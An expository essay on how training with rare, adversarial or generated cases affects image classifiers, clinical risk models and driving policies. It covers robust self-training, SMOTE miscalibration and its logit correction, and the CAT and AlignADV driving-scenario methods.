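The unlabelled images keep the new classifier close to the old one on common kinds of input. In linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the average squared disagreement between the new and old fits equals the variance-weighted distance used in the example. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the new fit's ordinary error is never higher than the old fit's, and that attacks don't raise the new fit's error. The proof assumes noise-free labels and attacks that never change the correct answer.

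The team tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a pixel limit of 8. All the classifiers used the same 28-layer network.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
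| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training cut the loss of ordinary accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4 for adversarial training, and from 11.2 to 5.5 for TRADES. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the unlabelled images also help normal training. Compared with normal training that also uses self-training, the remaining losses are 4.6 and 6.7 points, so the method removed about two fifths of the loss.

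Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%. With robust self-training, these figures rose to 95.8% and 75.1%. Many rare events are probably more like a tilted road sign than an optimised pattern of tiny pixel changes, so the usual CIFAR-10 results may overstate how much training on rare events reduces ordinary accuracy.

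Developers of driving software already have fleets that record far more ordinary traffic than anyone could label. A developer who retrains on generated cut-ins could add these recordings and penalise the new software for deciding differently from the old software in them, which requires no labels. The penalty would also preserve the old software's mistakes in ordinary traffic. If the old software ignores small drifts by other cars that sometimes turn into cut-ins, the two training goals would conflict.

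### More photographs, then generated ones

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues selected the unlabelled images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Robust self-training on these images beat the best earlier robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five percentage points. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), unlabelled images provided over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images did.

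Developers can also generate the extra images. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues used a generative model to make additional CIFAR-10 images for adversarial training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model that made more realistic images. Their method reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.6 points above the previous best, and beat earlier methods that had used outside photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, robust accuracy rose by eight points to 42.7%.

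The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, so it could not add new information about horses or ships. Its success suggests that adversarial training had been failing to extract information already in those images, so the training method may be at fault as well as a shortage of data.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went further, training a network on 300 million generated images and reaching 74% robust accuracy. They also trained many smaller networks to find out how far this approach could go. Their formula for the loss is

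L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. (This loss mixes ordinary and attacked performance.) As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Better generated images lower B and E, but the formula predicts that even flawless images would leave robust accuracy at about 90%.

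### Changing the training method

Training on adversarial images can even raise accuracy on ordinary ones, as it does with AdvProp, a training method from 2020. Many networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales each internal feature using its average and spread over the current batch of images. These statistics differ between adversarial and ordinary images, so those from a mixed batch suit neither. AdvProp normalises the two kinds separately but trains the rest of the network on both. For ordinary use, developers keep only the normalisation for ordinary images.

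A large network trained with AdvProp scored 0.7 points higher on ImageNet than the same network with normal training. This is good evidence that some of the usual loss of accuracy comes from how developers mix ordinary and adversarial images in training. It isn't evidence that one network can be both highly accurate and highly robust, because AdvProp uses adversarial images to improve recognition, not to defend against strong attacks.

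Some apparent improvements in robustness disappear under a stronger attack. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) examined methods that give extra weight to images near the decision boundary. Almost all of these methods beat plain adversarial training against projected gradient descent but did worse against AutoAttack, a standard test that combines several attacks. The extra weight had reduced the classifier's margin on easier images, which left them more vulnerable to AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues both used gradient attacks for their main robustness figures, so those figures are probably somewhat too high, though this problem doesn't affect their ordinary accuracy figures.

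*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats training images near the decision boundary differently from the rest. These were the CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly but that a very weak attack, at a tenth of the usual limit, could make it misclassify. Changing the strength of the attack on these images during training affected ordinary accuracy but had almost no effect on the network's final robustness. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

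Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each training image, such as different crops, then attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction for this blend should match a blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. This encourages the network's outputs to change gradually instead of jumping at a boundary.

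The table compares the basic version with plain adversarial training. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and WideResNet is the larger of the two networks.

| Image collection and network | Ordinary accuracy, plain | Ordinary accuracy, Robust Alignment | Robust accuracy, plain | Robust accuracy, Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
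| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 87.5% | 87.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 60.0% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 46.8% | 17.1% | 17.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 47.8% | 49.3% | 20.0% | 21.3% |

Robust accuracy rose in all six comparisons without a meaningful loss of ordinary accuracy, but most of the gains were about one percentage point. The paper overstates the result when it claims the best performance on both measures across both networks. With WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, TRADES had an ordinary accuracy of 51.1%, higher than any version of Robust Alignment.

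The researchers also combined their method with a stronger existing one and tested it on a variant of ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the combined method reached 82.8% ordinary and 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for the best recent competing method.

### How much of the gap remains

Without extra images, better training methods have barely reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet that Raghunathan and colleagues used in 2020 had 95.2% ordinary accuracy after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. In 2026, Robust Alignment reached 87.5% with the same network design, recovering only 0.2 points. Robust self-training had already recovered 4.5 points by using unlabelled images. The two papers' training set-ups differ in some details, but not by enough to explain the difference between these gains.

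Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still treat adversarial training on generated images as the state of the art. They also train the classifier so that its internal features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the original. They report that this improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they started from networks already trained on large image collections and added 4 million generated images. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison, which ends in 2024, were on average still less accurate on ordinary images than comparable normally trained networks.

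Robust accuracy has much more room to improve than ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, compared with 74% under attack for their own best model. The computing required is a major obstacle. Running a ten-step attack on every training image makes each training step take about nine times as much computing, and their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They matched the previous best robustness with 20% less computing in training and 70% less in use, but they estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful AI chips then available.

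Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, which marks answers against an image's original label even when the attack has changed what people see in it. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it.

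This finding also weakens the argument from separation. CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are always at least 54 levels apart, yet a change of 8 levels can alter what people see. The photographs are too sparse to show the boundaries between classes. For about nine images in ten, human performance still suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. For the rest, the attack may have changed the correct answer, and in that case more data or a better training method cannot make the original label right.

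## The case that oversampling rare cases distorts predicted risk

Adding rare cases to training data can make a classifier less useful in ordinary conditions, even if it still tells two classes apart as well as before. Suppose a developer copies the records of the few cancer patients in her data until they make up half of it. The classifier may still rank patients correctly from low to high risk, but it will report a high risk for many healthy people because cancer was so common in its training data. Clinical statisticians press this objection hardest. They see the main harm of adding rare cases as a loss of calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

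### How the training share changes the odds

Let π be the disease's base rate among the patients the classifier will serve, and let s be its share of the training data. Let LR(x), the likelihood ratio, be how much more common a patient's test results x are among sick people than among healthy ones. The odds of having the disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. By Bayes' rule,

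true odds = π/(1 − π) × LR(x).

A classifier that learns its training data perfectly will instead report

reported odds = s/(1 − s) × LR(x).

Copying sick patients or discarding healthy ones at random changes s but leaves LR(x) as it was. Dividing the reported odds by the true odds therefore gives

reported odds / true odds = [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − π)/π].

If a disease affects 1% of patients and the developer raises its share of the training data to 50%, the odds of disease in the data rise from 1/99 to 1, so every patient's predicted odds come out 99 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 2% has odds of 2/98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 2.02, which is a predicted risk of 2.02/3.02, or 67%.

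| True risk | Reported risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

The order of the patients hasn't changed, so a measure of ranking alone will not detect the problem, but a doctor who acts on the predicted risks will notice it. If she orders a biopsy whenever the predicted risk reaches 10%, she expects to find one cancer in ten patients at that cutoff. This classifier assigns a 10% risk to patients whose true risk is 0.11%, so she would find one in about 890.

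The same arithmetic applies to driving software. If 1 in 1,000 small drifts by a neighbouring vehicle turns into a dangerous cut-in, but generated cut-ins make up half the drifts in the training data, the software will give an average drift a 50% chance of becoming a cut-in. The odds it assigns will be 999 times too high.

### The correction and when it is exact

Because the error multiplies the odds by a constant, the developer can remove it after training. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, and dividing the odds by 99 is the same as subtracting log 99, or 4.60, from the logit. The patient with a reported risk of 67% has a logit of 0.70. Subtracting 4.60 gives −3.89, which converts back to 2%. (Weighting each sick patient by 1/99 during training would also work, like the importance weights in crash tests, but that cancels the rebalancing.)

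In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived a correction of this kind and tested it on simulated data and on patients from the International Stroke Trial. The uncorrected classifiers were very poorly calibrated. The corrected ones were generally much better calibrated and just as good at separating patients who had the outcome from those who did not.

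The correction is exact only if the sick and healthy patients in the training data each resemble those the classifier will be used on. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful for a class with few examples. The classifier must also have learned the probabilities in its training data correctly, and the developer needs the right base rate. If 5% of a hospital's patients have the disease instead of 1%, the uncorrected odds are only 19 times too high, and subtracting log 99 from the log-odds makes them about five times too low.

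### SMOTE

Exact copies encourage a classifier to memorise a few patients. In 2002, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, in *SMOTE*, proposed making new rare cases by interpolation instead. SMOTE stands for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. It picks a rare case xᵢ, finds its nearest neighbours within the same class (usually five), picks one of them, xⱼ, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

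x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose one cancer patient is 50 years old with a 40 mm tumour and another is 60 with an 80 mm tumour. If λ is 0.25, the synthetic patient is 52.5 years old with a 50 mm tumour.

This patient is plausible, but interpolation can also produce very unlikely ones. If a disease affects infants and the elderly, and the data contain only a handful of each, SMOTE may create sick 40-year-olds. Even when the synthetic cases are plausible, they tend to be less spread out than the real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical work showing that synthetic cases generally don't follow the distribution of the real ones. SMOTE therefore changes LR(x) as well as s, and subtracting a constant can't fully undo that. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) confirmed this on real data, where the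 standard correction repaired the effect of discarding common cases but not that of SMOTE.

### Simulations with a known answer

In a simulation, researchers set the true risks themselves, so they can measure exactly how far a model's predictions depart from them. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to test logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an event as a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics. The researchers varied the number of patients (2,500 or 5,000), the number of characteristics (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the event (30%, 10% or 1%), which gave 24 scenarios. They ran each scenario 2,000 times, training models on the original data and on three versions in which half the patients had the event. They made these versions by copying rare cases, discarding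 common ones, or creating synthetic rare cases with SMOTE.

They measured each model's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than one without it. Balancing the data did not systematically improve AUC. The median AUC was never higher with balanced data than with the original data, and discarding common cases often lowered it.

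They measured calibration mainly by the calibration intercept, the amount that has to be added to the predicted logits to make them right on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means that the predicted risks are too high. For models trained on the original data, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. For balanced data, it was close to what the formula for the odds predicts:

| Patients with the event | Intercept predicted by the formula | Median intercept after balancing |
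|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Adjusting the intercept removed nearly all of the overall shift in predicted risk. But SMOTE, and to a lesser extent copying rare cases, also made predictions too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Adjusting the intercept doesn't fix this because it changes all the logits by the same amount.

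Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also predicted ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour, about 20% of whom had a malignant one. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. Without balancing, a predicted-risk cutoff of 50% caught about 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the women with benign tumours. Balancing raised these figures to about 70% and 25%. Keeping the original data and lowering the cutoff to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect.

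Balancing therefore gave no benefit that a lower cutoff could not, and it made the predicted risks unreliable. The team subtracted the harm of unnecessary treatment from the benefit of finding cancers, weighting the two by the doctor's chosen cutoff. By this measure, following the balanced models was worse than treating nobody at cutoffs of 30% or more.

Because logistic regression is a simple method, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with more flexible ones in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They built 30 models by combining six learning methods with five versions of the data, four balanced in different ways and one left unchanged. Their 18 scenarios varied the number of characteristics (8 or 16), the sample size (three sizes) and the share of patients with events (50%, 20% or 2%).

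Models trained on balanced data overestimated risk whenever the event was uncommon. The main exception was random forests, which average many decision trees and often stayed well calibrated when the researchers copied rare cases. At a 2% event rate, even the models trained on the original data had unstable calibration, but their errors were centred on zero.

The effect on AUC depended on the learning method. At 2%, every form of balancing raised the AUC of random forests and support vector machines (which look for the widest gap between two classes) and lowered that of XGBoost, which builds many small trees in sequence. For logistic regression, discarding common cases lowered the AUC, and the other forms made no noticeable difference.

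Carriero and colleagues concluded that adjusting predictions after training can't always correct the distortion. This holds for the adjustment they used, which shifts all the logits equally. Rescaling the logits as well might correct more of it, but that requires enough real cases to estimate the scale. In a few scenarios, adjusted random forests and support vector machines trained on balanced data did slightly better than those trained on the original data. This advantage did not appear in the team's test on intensive-care records, where every kind of balancing led to overestimated risks of death, including for the random forest trained on copied cases.

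### Results from patient records

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three kinds of balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none).

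One of their datasets shows both the shift in odds and the trouble with SMOTE. About 4% of the people in it had undiagnosed diabetes, so balancing the classes should multiply the odds by 24, and subtracting log 24, or 3.18, from the log odds should undo it. The last column applies this correction to the published XGBoost results.

| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Intercept after subtracting log 24 |
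|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 | not needed |
| Rare cases copied | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 | −0.09 |
| Common cases discarded | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 | −0.24 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 | +1.37 |

The correction works well after copying or discarding cases. After SMOTE, it is too strong and leaves the predicted odds about four times too low. XGBoost can probably separate many of the synthetic patients from the real ones, in which case the synthetic patients have less influence on its predictions for real patients.

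Training on the original data doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In Andersen and colleagues' largest dataset, on low blood sugar in intensive care, a random forest trained this way predicted risks that were far too extreme. Discarding common cases raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, the only clear improvement in the study, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

A Brier score is easier to judge against that of a model that predicts the base rate for every patient. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* makes this comparison for a dataset in which about 11% of patients had the disease. Predicting 11% for everyone would score about 0.10. XGBoost scored 0.080 without SMOTE and 0.112 with it, so its probabilities with SMOTE were worse than predicting 11% for everyone.

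Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for direct comparisons and found 14 that measured calibration. Nine reported that oversampling made it worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results. AI systems did the screening, mostly from titles and abstracts. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that SMOTE caused only a small loss of calibration in tree-based models across five datasets, and argues that better separation of the classes usually justifies this loss. It treats discarding common cases as much more dangerous.

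### When more alarms are the goal

Many safety systems either raise an alarm or stay silent, without reporting a probability. A developer may want more alarms because a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* makes a similar argument for clinics. Its balanced models overestimated risk, but they could still be useful where doctors only need to separate low-risk from high-risk patients.

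Balancing the training data is an awkward way to choose how many false alarms to accept. If one missed case is as bad as w false alarms, the best rule is to raise an alarm when the true risk exceeds 1/(1 + w). With a 1% base rate, a model trained on balanced data reports 50% when the true risk is 1%. Using the common cutoff of 50% therefore treats one missed case as equal to 99 false alarms, even if nobody intended that. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same model and cutoff would treat a missed case as equal to only four false alarms. A developer with calibrated probabilities can choose w explicitly and change it without retraining.

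Balancing is easier to defend when it improves the ranking of patients, because changing the cutoff can't do that. Intharah and colleagues review a 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets in which Kovács found that SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. The benefit mostly disappears with stronger methods. In Intharah and colleagues' own tests, SMOTE made no significant difference to AUC for random forests or boosted trees, and it slightly reduced the AUC of TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables.

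Some published benefits are also inflated because researchers applied SMOTE before setting aside test patients, so their models trained on synthetic patients made partly from the test patients. Intharah and colleagues examined the full text of 110 applications and found this mistake in 46. Only two of the 110 assessed calibration.

### Long-tailed image recognition

Image researchers face the same problem with many classes at once. In a long-tailed collection, a few classes have most of the images and many have only a handful. Researchers usually aim for a low balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class, so a bird species with five photographs counts as much as one with 500. That is a legitimate goal for a catalogue of species, but it differs from predicting how likely each species is at a particular bird table.

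Logit adjustment reaches this goal without copying any images. As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, the developer trains on the natural frequencies and then subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from its score. Suppose a network gives a common bird a probability of 90% and a bird that is 100 times rarer 9%. Dividing each probability by its class's share makes the rare bird's score ten times as high as the common bird's, so the network now chooses the rare bird. Some photographs of common birds will now get the wrong label, but the developer still has the original probabilities.

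Developers can also build the adjustment into training. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compared this approach with balanced sampling, which shows the network every class equally often. It used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. All three networks also used the paper's own augmentation method.

| Method | All classes | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
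|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using balanced sampling and logit adjustment together corrects for the same imbalance twice, as if rare classes were more common than the others. Dropping balanced sampling gains 13.7 points on common classes and loses 5.3 on rare ones. Logit adjustment alone has the best average here because the average counts every class equally. If the test images had the same class frequencies as the training images, common classes would make up most of the average, and balanced sampling alone might well score highest.

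Two-stage training separates learning what things look like from learning how common they are. The network first learns visual features from images at their natural frequencies. The developer then freezes those features and retrains only the last layer on balanced samples. Kang and colleagues proposed this method in 2020 and reported that it worked better than balancing from the start, which suggests that balancing does much of its damage while the features are still forming.

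Some of the original imbalance can remain after the second stage of training. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the class frequencies implied by a trained network's own predictions and corrects for those instead of the class counts in the training data. This raised the accuracy of Kang and colleagues' method from 49.6% to 50.1% on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, and from 71.2% to 72.6% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. A more accurate network can still give unreliable probabilities. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhong and colleagues in which networks trained on long-tailed data were overconfident even after two-stage training.

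### Whether generated medical images escape the problem

A copied scan adds no new information, and SMOTE can only blend the cases it has. A generative model trained on a wider collection could add more. For example, it might learn what a rare rash looks like from photographs of light skin and what dark skin looks like from photographs of other conditions, then combine the two to generate images of the rash on dark skin.

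Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained classifiers on real tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs supplemented with images from diffusion models. The added images made classifiers more robust in all three areas and improved diagnostic accuracy for under-represented groups, especially on images from sources outside the training data. This is good evidence that generated images can carry useful information, but accuracy doesn't measure whether 10% of cases with a predicted risk of 10% are positive.

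The evidence that generators help is weaker for tabular data. Sakho and colleagues (2026), whose work Intharah and colleagues review, compared ten rebalancing methods, including diffusion models, on 13 datasets. On most of the datasets, a strong learning method did about as well without rebalancing. Intharah and colleagues found no study that compared learned generators with both SMOTE and untouched data across many datasets and measured calibration.

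Adding generated images of a rare condition would shift the predicted odds even if the images were flawless. Suppose a hospital has scans from 9,900 healthy patients and 100 with a rare tumour, and a developer adds 9,800 generated tumour scans. Tumours now make up half the training data, so the classifier will overstate the odds of a tumour by a factor of 99, just as it would if the developer had added copies of the real tumour scans. If the generated scans match real ones perfectly, subtracting log 99 from the predicted log-odds corrects the error.

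If the generated scans differ from real ones, the classifier may learn to detect that difference instead of the tumours. In this example, all the generated scans show tumours and all the healthy scans are real, so any faint texture left by the generator would appear only in training scans with tumours. The classifier could then miss real tumours, which don't have that texture. Generating healthy scans with the same model would make the texture useless for identifying tumours.

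Adding images of an under-represented group need not distort predicted risk. If 1% of dark-skinned patients have a certain skin cancer, the developer can generate 10,000 photographs of dark skin and include the cancer in 100 of them. The group's share of the training data rises, but 1% of its images still show the cancer, so the training data don't push the predicted risks for those patients up or down.

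## What driving experiments show about ordinary traffic

To find out whether training on generated crashes has made a car worse at everyday driving, a developer has to test it in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. The developer then compares both scores with those of a car trained only on recorded traffic.

If some loss is unavoidable, ordinary driving should get worse even with plenty of data, at least where a dangerous manoeuvre begins like a harmless one. If the loss comes from limited data and poor training, it should shrink as the generated events improve. If the training data make danger look too common, the car should drive too cautiously. Liu and Feng warn that overestimating how often other road users behave dangerously can make a car's decisions over-conservative, while underestimating it can lead to unexpected failures.

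Collision rates can't show whether a car is too cautious, because a car that barely moves rarely hits anything. Testers also need to measure the car's speed and how much of its route it completes.

### Closed-loop adversarial training

Much of this research builds on CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), a 2023 method that starts from a recorded traffic scene. A network trained to predict traffic proposes several paths that one nearby vehicle might take, and CAT picks the one most likely to end in a collision with the ego vehicle. Reinforcement learning then trains the ego vehicle in the altered scene. The loop is "closed" because CAT chooses later paths based on the ego vehicle's latest behaviour.

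Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, set out the score behind this choice as a product of three probabilities:

score = P(path) × P(ego vehicle's response, given the path) × P(collision, given both).

The first factor is the traffic prior, which plays the same role as f in the reweighting formula for traffic generators. In an invented example, the last two factors are combined into a single crash probability:

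| Path | Probability in ordinary traffic | Crash probability, early in training | Score | Crash probability, later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.01% | 0.00009 |
| Cuts in close | 9% | 15% | 0.0135 | 5% | 0.0045 |
| Swerves into the ego vehicle | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 | 90% | 0.0090 |

Early in training, CAT picks the close cut-in, and the ego vehicle learns to brake for it. The cut-in then scores lower than the swerve, which the ego vehicle can't dodge however well it drives, so CAT picks the swerve from then on. As the ego vehicle improves, a growing share of its training can consist of unavoidable crashes.

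### Why unavoidable crashes could teach caution

Reinforcement learning works by comparing actions. If the car being trained loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle that cuts in and nothing for braking in time, it learns to brake. If it loses 10 points whatever it does, it learns nothing about how to respond. Mei and colleagues argue that such unavoidable crashes make the car drive too cautiously or even cause training to collapse.

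The caution comes from decisions that the car makes earlier. Suppose a car that drives briskly scores 50 points in an ordinary scene and −50 when another vehicle swerves into it. A slow car scores only 40 in an ordinary scene, but 20 in the swerve, because the other vehicle has crossed the road before it arrives. If a share u of the training scenes contains the swerve, the average scores are

brisk: 50 − 100u; slow: 40 − 20u.

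Driving slowly is better when u, the probability of a swerve, is above 12.5%. If the swerve happens once in a million real trips, driving briskly is better by almost 10 points, but a car that met the swerve in one in five training scenes will have learned to drive slowly. That behaviour suits its training scenes rather than real traffic, much as a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients overstates everyone's risk.

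Testers also need to define "unavoidable" carefully. The slow car in this example avoided the crash, so they have to decide how much progress a driver can be expected to give up before they call a crash unavoidable.

### Training a generator to leave a way out

Mei and colleagues designed a training system called AlignADV to remove unavoidable crashes. They used 480 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 382 for training and 98 for testing. Each scene runs for nine seconds in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The first second supplies only the vehicles' history. The ego vehicle sets its steering and acceleration ten times a second.

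The generator proposes 32 paths for a vehicle in each scene, and a rule-based expert driver tries to cope with every one. A path counts as resolvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route, so it can't pass the test by parking. Mei and colleagues then pair a resolvable path with an unresolvable one from the same scene and retrain the generator to favour the first. Their method, direct preference optimisation, is also common in language-model training. It minimises

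−ln σ(β × [ln(g(a)/f(a)) − ln(g(b)/f(b))]),

where a is the resolvable path, b is the unresolvable one, f is the original generator's probability for a path and g is the new one's. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start g equals f, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, the bracket becomes 1.39. With the paper's β of 0.05, the loss falls only to 0.659, so the generator still has good reason to move further.

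Preference training cut the number of unresolvable paths from 606 to 20, raising the resolvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. These percentages match a total of 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes. The paths remained just as threatening, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.577 seconds, compared with 0.582 before. They also remained nearly as varied, with the average distance between two proposed paths falling from 2.77 to 2.71 metres.

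Removing the unresolvable paths can matter even though they made up only 4% of the original paths. The original generator produced an average of 1.3 of them per scene, and CAT will tend to pick them because it selects paths that lead to collisions.

The expert driver is an imperfect test of whether a scenario is resolvable. It has access to the exact future positions of all other vehicles, so it can brake for a cut-in before there is any sign of one. Some scenarios may therefore count as resolvable even though no driver without this information could avoid a crash. The expert also keeps to its planned lane and only brakes or accelerates, so a scenario may count as unresolvable even though a driver could avoid a crash by steering around the other car.

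### Choosing scenarios by predicted failure

Even a resolvable scenario is a waste of time if the car has already mastered it. AlignADV estimates the car's current probability p of success in each scenario and draws scenarios in proportion to 1 − p. A scenario with a 30% chance of success comes up seven times as often as one with a 90% chance.

Simulating every scenario after every update would take too long, so a network predicts p. One input is a "behavioural fingerprint", which records how the car would steer and accelerate in 149 standard situations. The network also receives the actions the car would take at 20 moments from an earlier run of the same scenario, along with the car's own value estimates for those actions and those of two expert networks. AlignADV updates the predictions every 25,000 simulation steps.

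At best, the predictor was right 72.9% of the time. In the tenth of cases it rated most likely to end in failure, the car failed 88.5% of the time. Removing the fingerprint lowered these figures only to 72.8% and 87.4%, although Mei and colleagues call it essential. Removing summary statistics of the value estimates lowered them more, to 69.8% and 83.6%.

This sampling rule would be risky without the resolvability filter. The car always fails in an unresolvable scenario, so p is zero and the scenario gets the highest possible weight. Mei and colleagues tested the rule only with their filtered generator, so their results don't show how much it would help or harm a car trained with CAT's unfiltered scenarios.

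AlignADV also steadily raises the chance that a training run contains a newly generated dangerous path, from zero at the start to 90% halfway through training, and then holds it there. After that point, at most one run in ten shows the car ordinary recorded traffic. If frequent danger were enough to make ordinary driving worse, this schedule should produce that effect.

### AlignADV's results in both kinds of traffic

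The table gives average results on the 98 test scenes. In ordinary traffic, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. "Completion" is the share of the route that the car covers. The methods in the last four rows all use the resolvable generator but choose scenarios differently.

| Training | Crashes, ordinary | Completion, ordinary | Crashes, adversarial | Completion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
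| Recorded traffic only (replay) | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Resolvable, random choice | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Resolvable, fixed difficulty ratings | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
| Resolvable, past performance | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
| Resolvable, predicted failure (full AlignADV) | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

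Compared with replay-only training, the full method made the car safer and took it further along its route in both kinds of traffic. CAT, which has no protection against unavoidable crashes, also did better than replay-only training on all four measures. In this experiment, training on dangerous traffic didn't harm ordinary driving, even in the form that critics consider harmful.

Filtering out unresolvable paths lowered ordinary crashes by 1.2 points and raised completion by 2.1. Choosing by predicted failure lowered crashes by another 3.0 points and raised completion by 1.5. Resolvability plausibly matters more for completion because an overly cautious car covers less ground. However, repeated training runs with the same method typically differed by one to three points, so chance could explain the smaller changes, including the drop in crashes from CAT to the resolvable generator.

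Mei and colleagues don't report speed, but route completion gives a rough check on whether AlignADV's car avoided crashes by driving very slowly. If runs that ended in a crash covered half the route on average, the replay-only car must have covered 79% of the route in its other runs, and AlignADV's car 83%. AlignADV's car still got further in those other runs as long as crashed runs covered more than about 7% of the route. This check ignores runs that ended for other reasons, such as leaving the road.

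### A weak car has room to improve at everything

The replay-only car crashed in almost one in five eight-second runs, or about once every 43 seconds of driving. AlignADV's car crashed about once every 68 seconds, which is still far too often for use on public roads.

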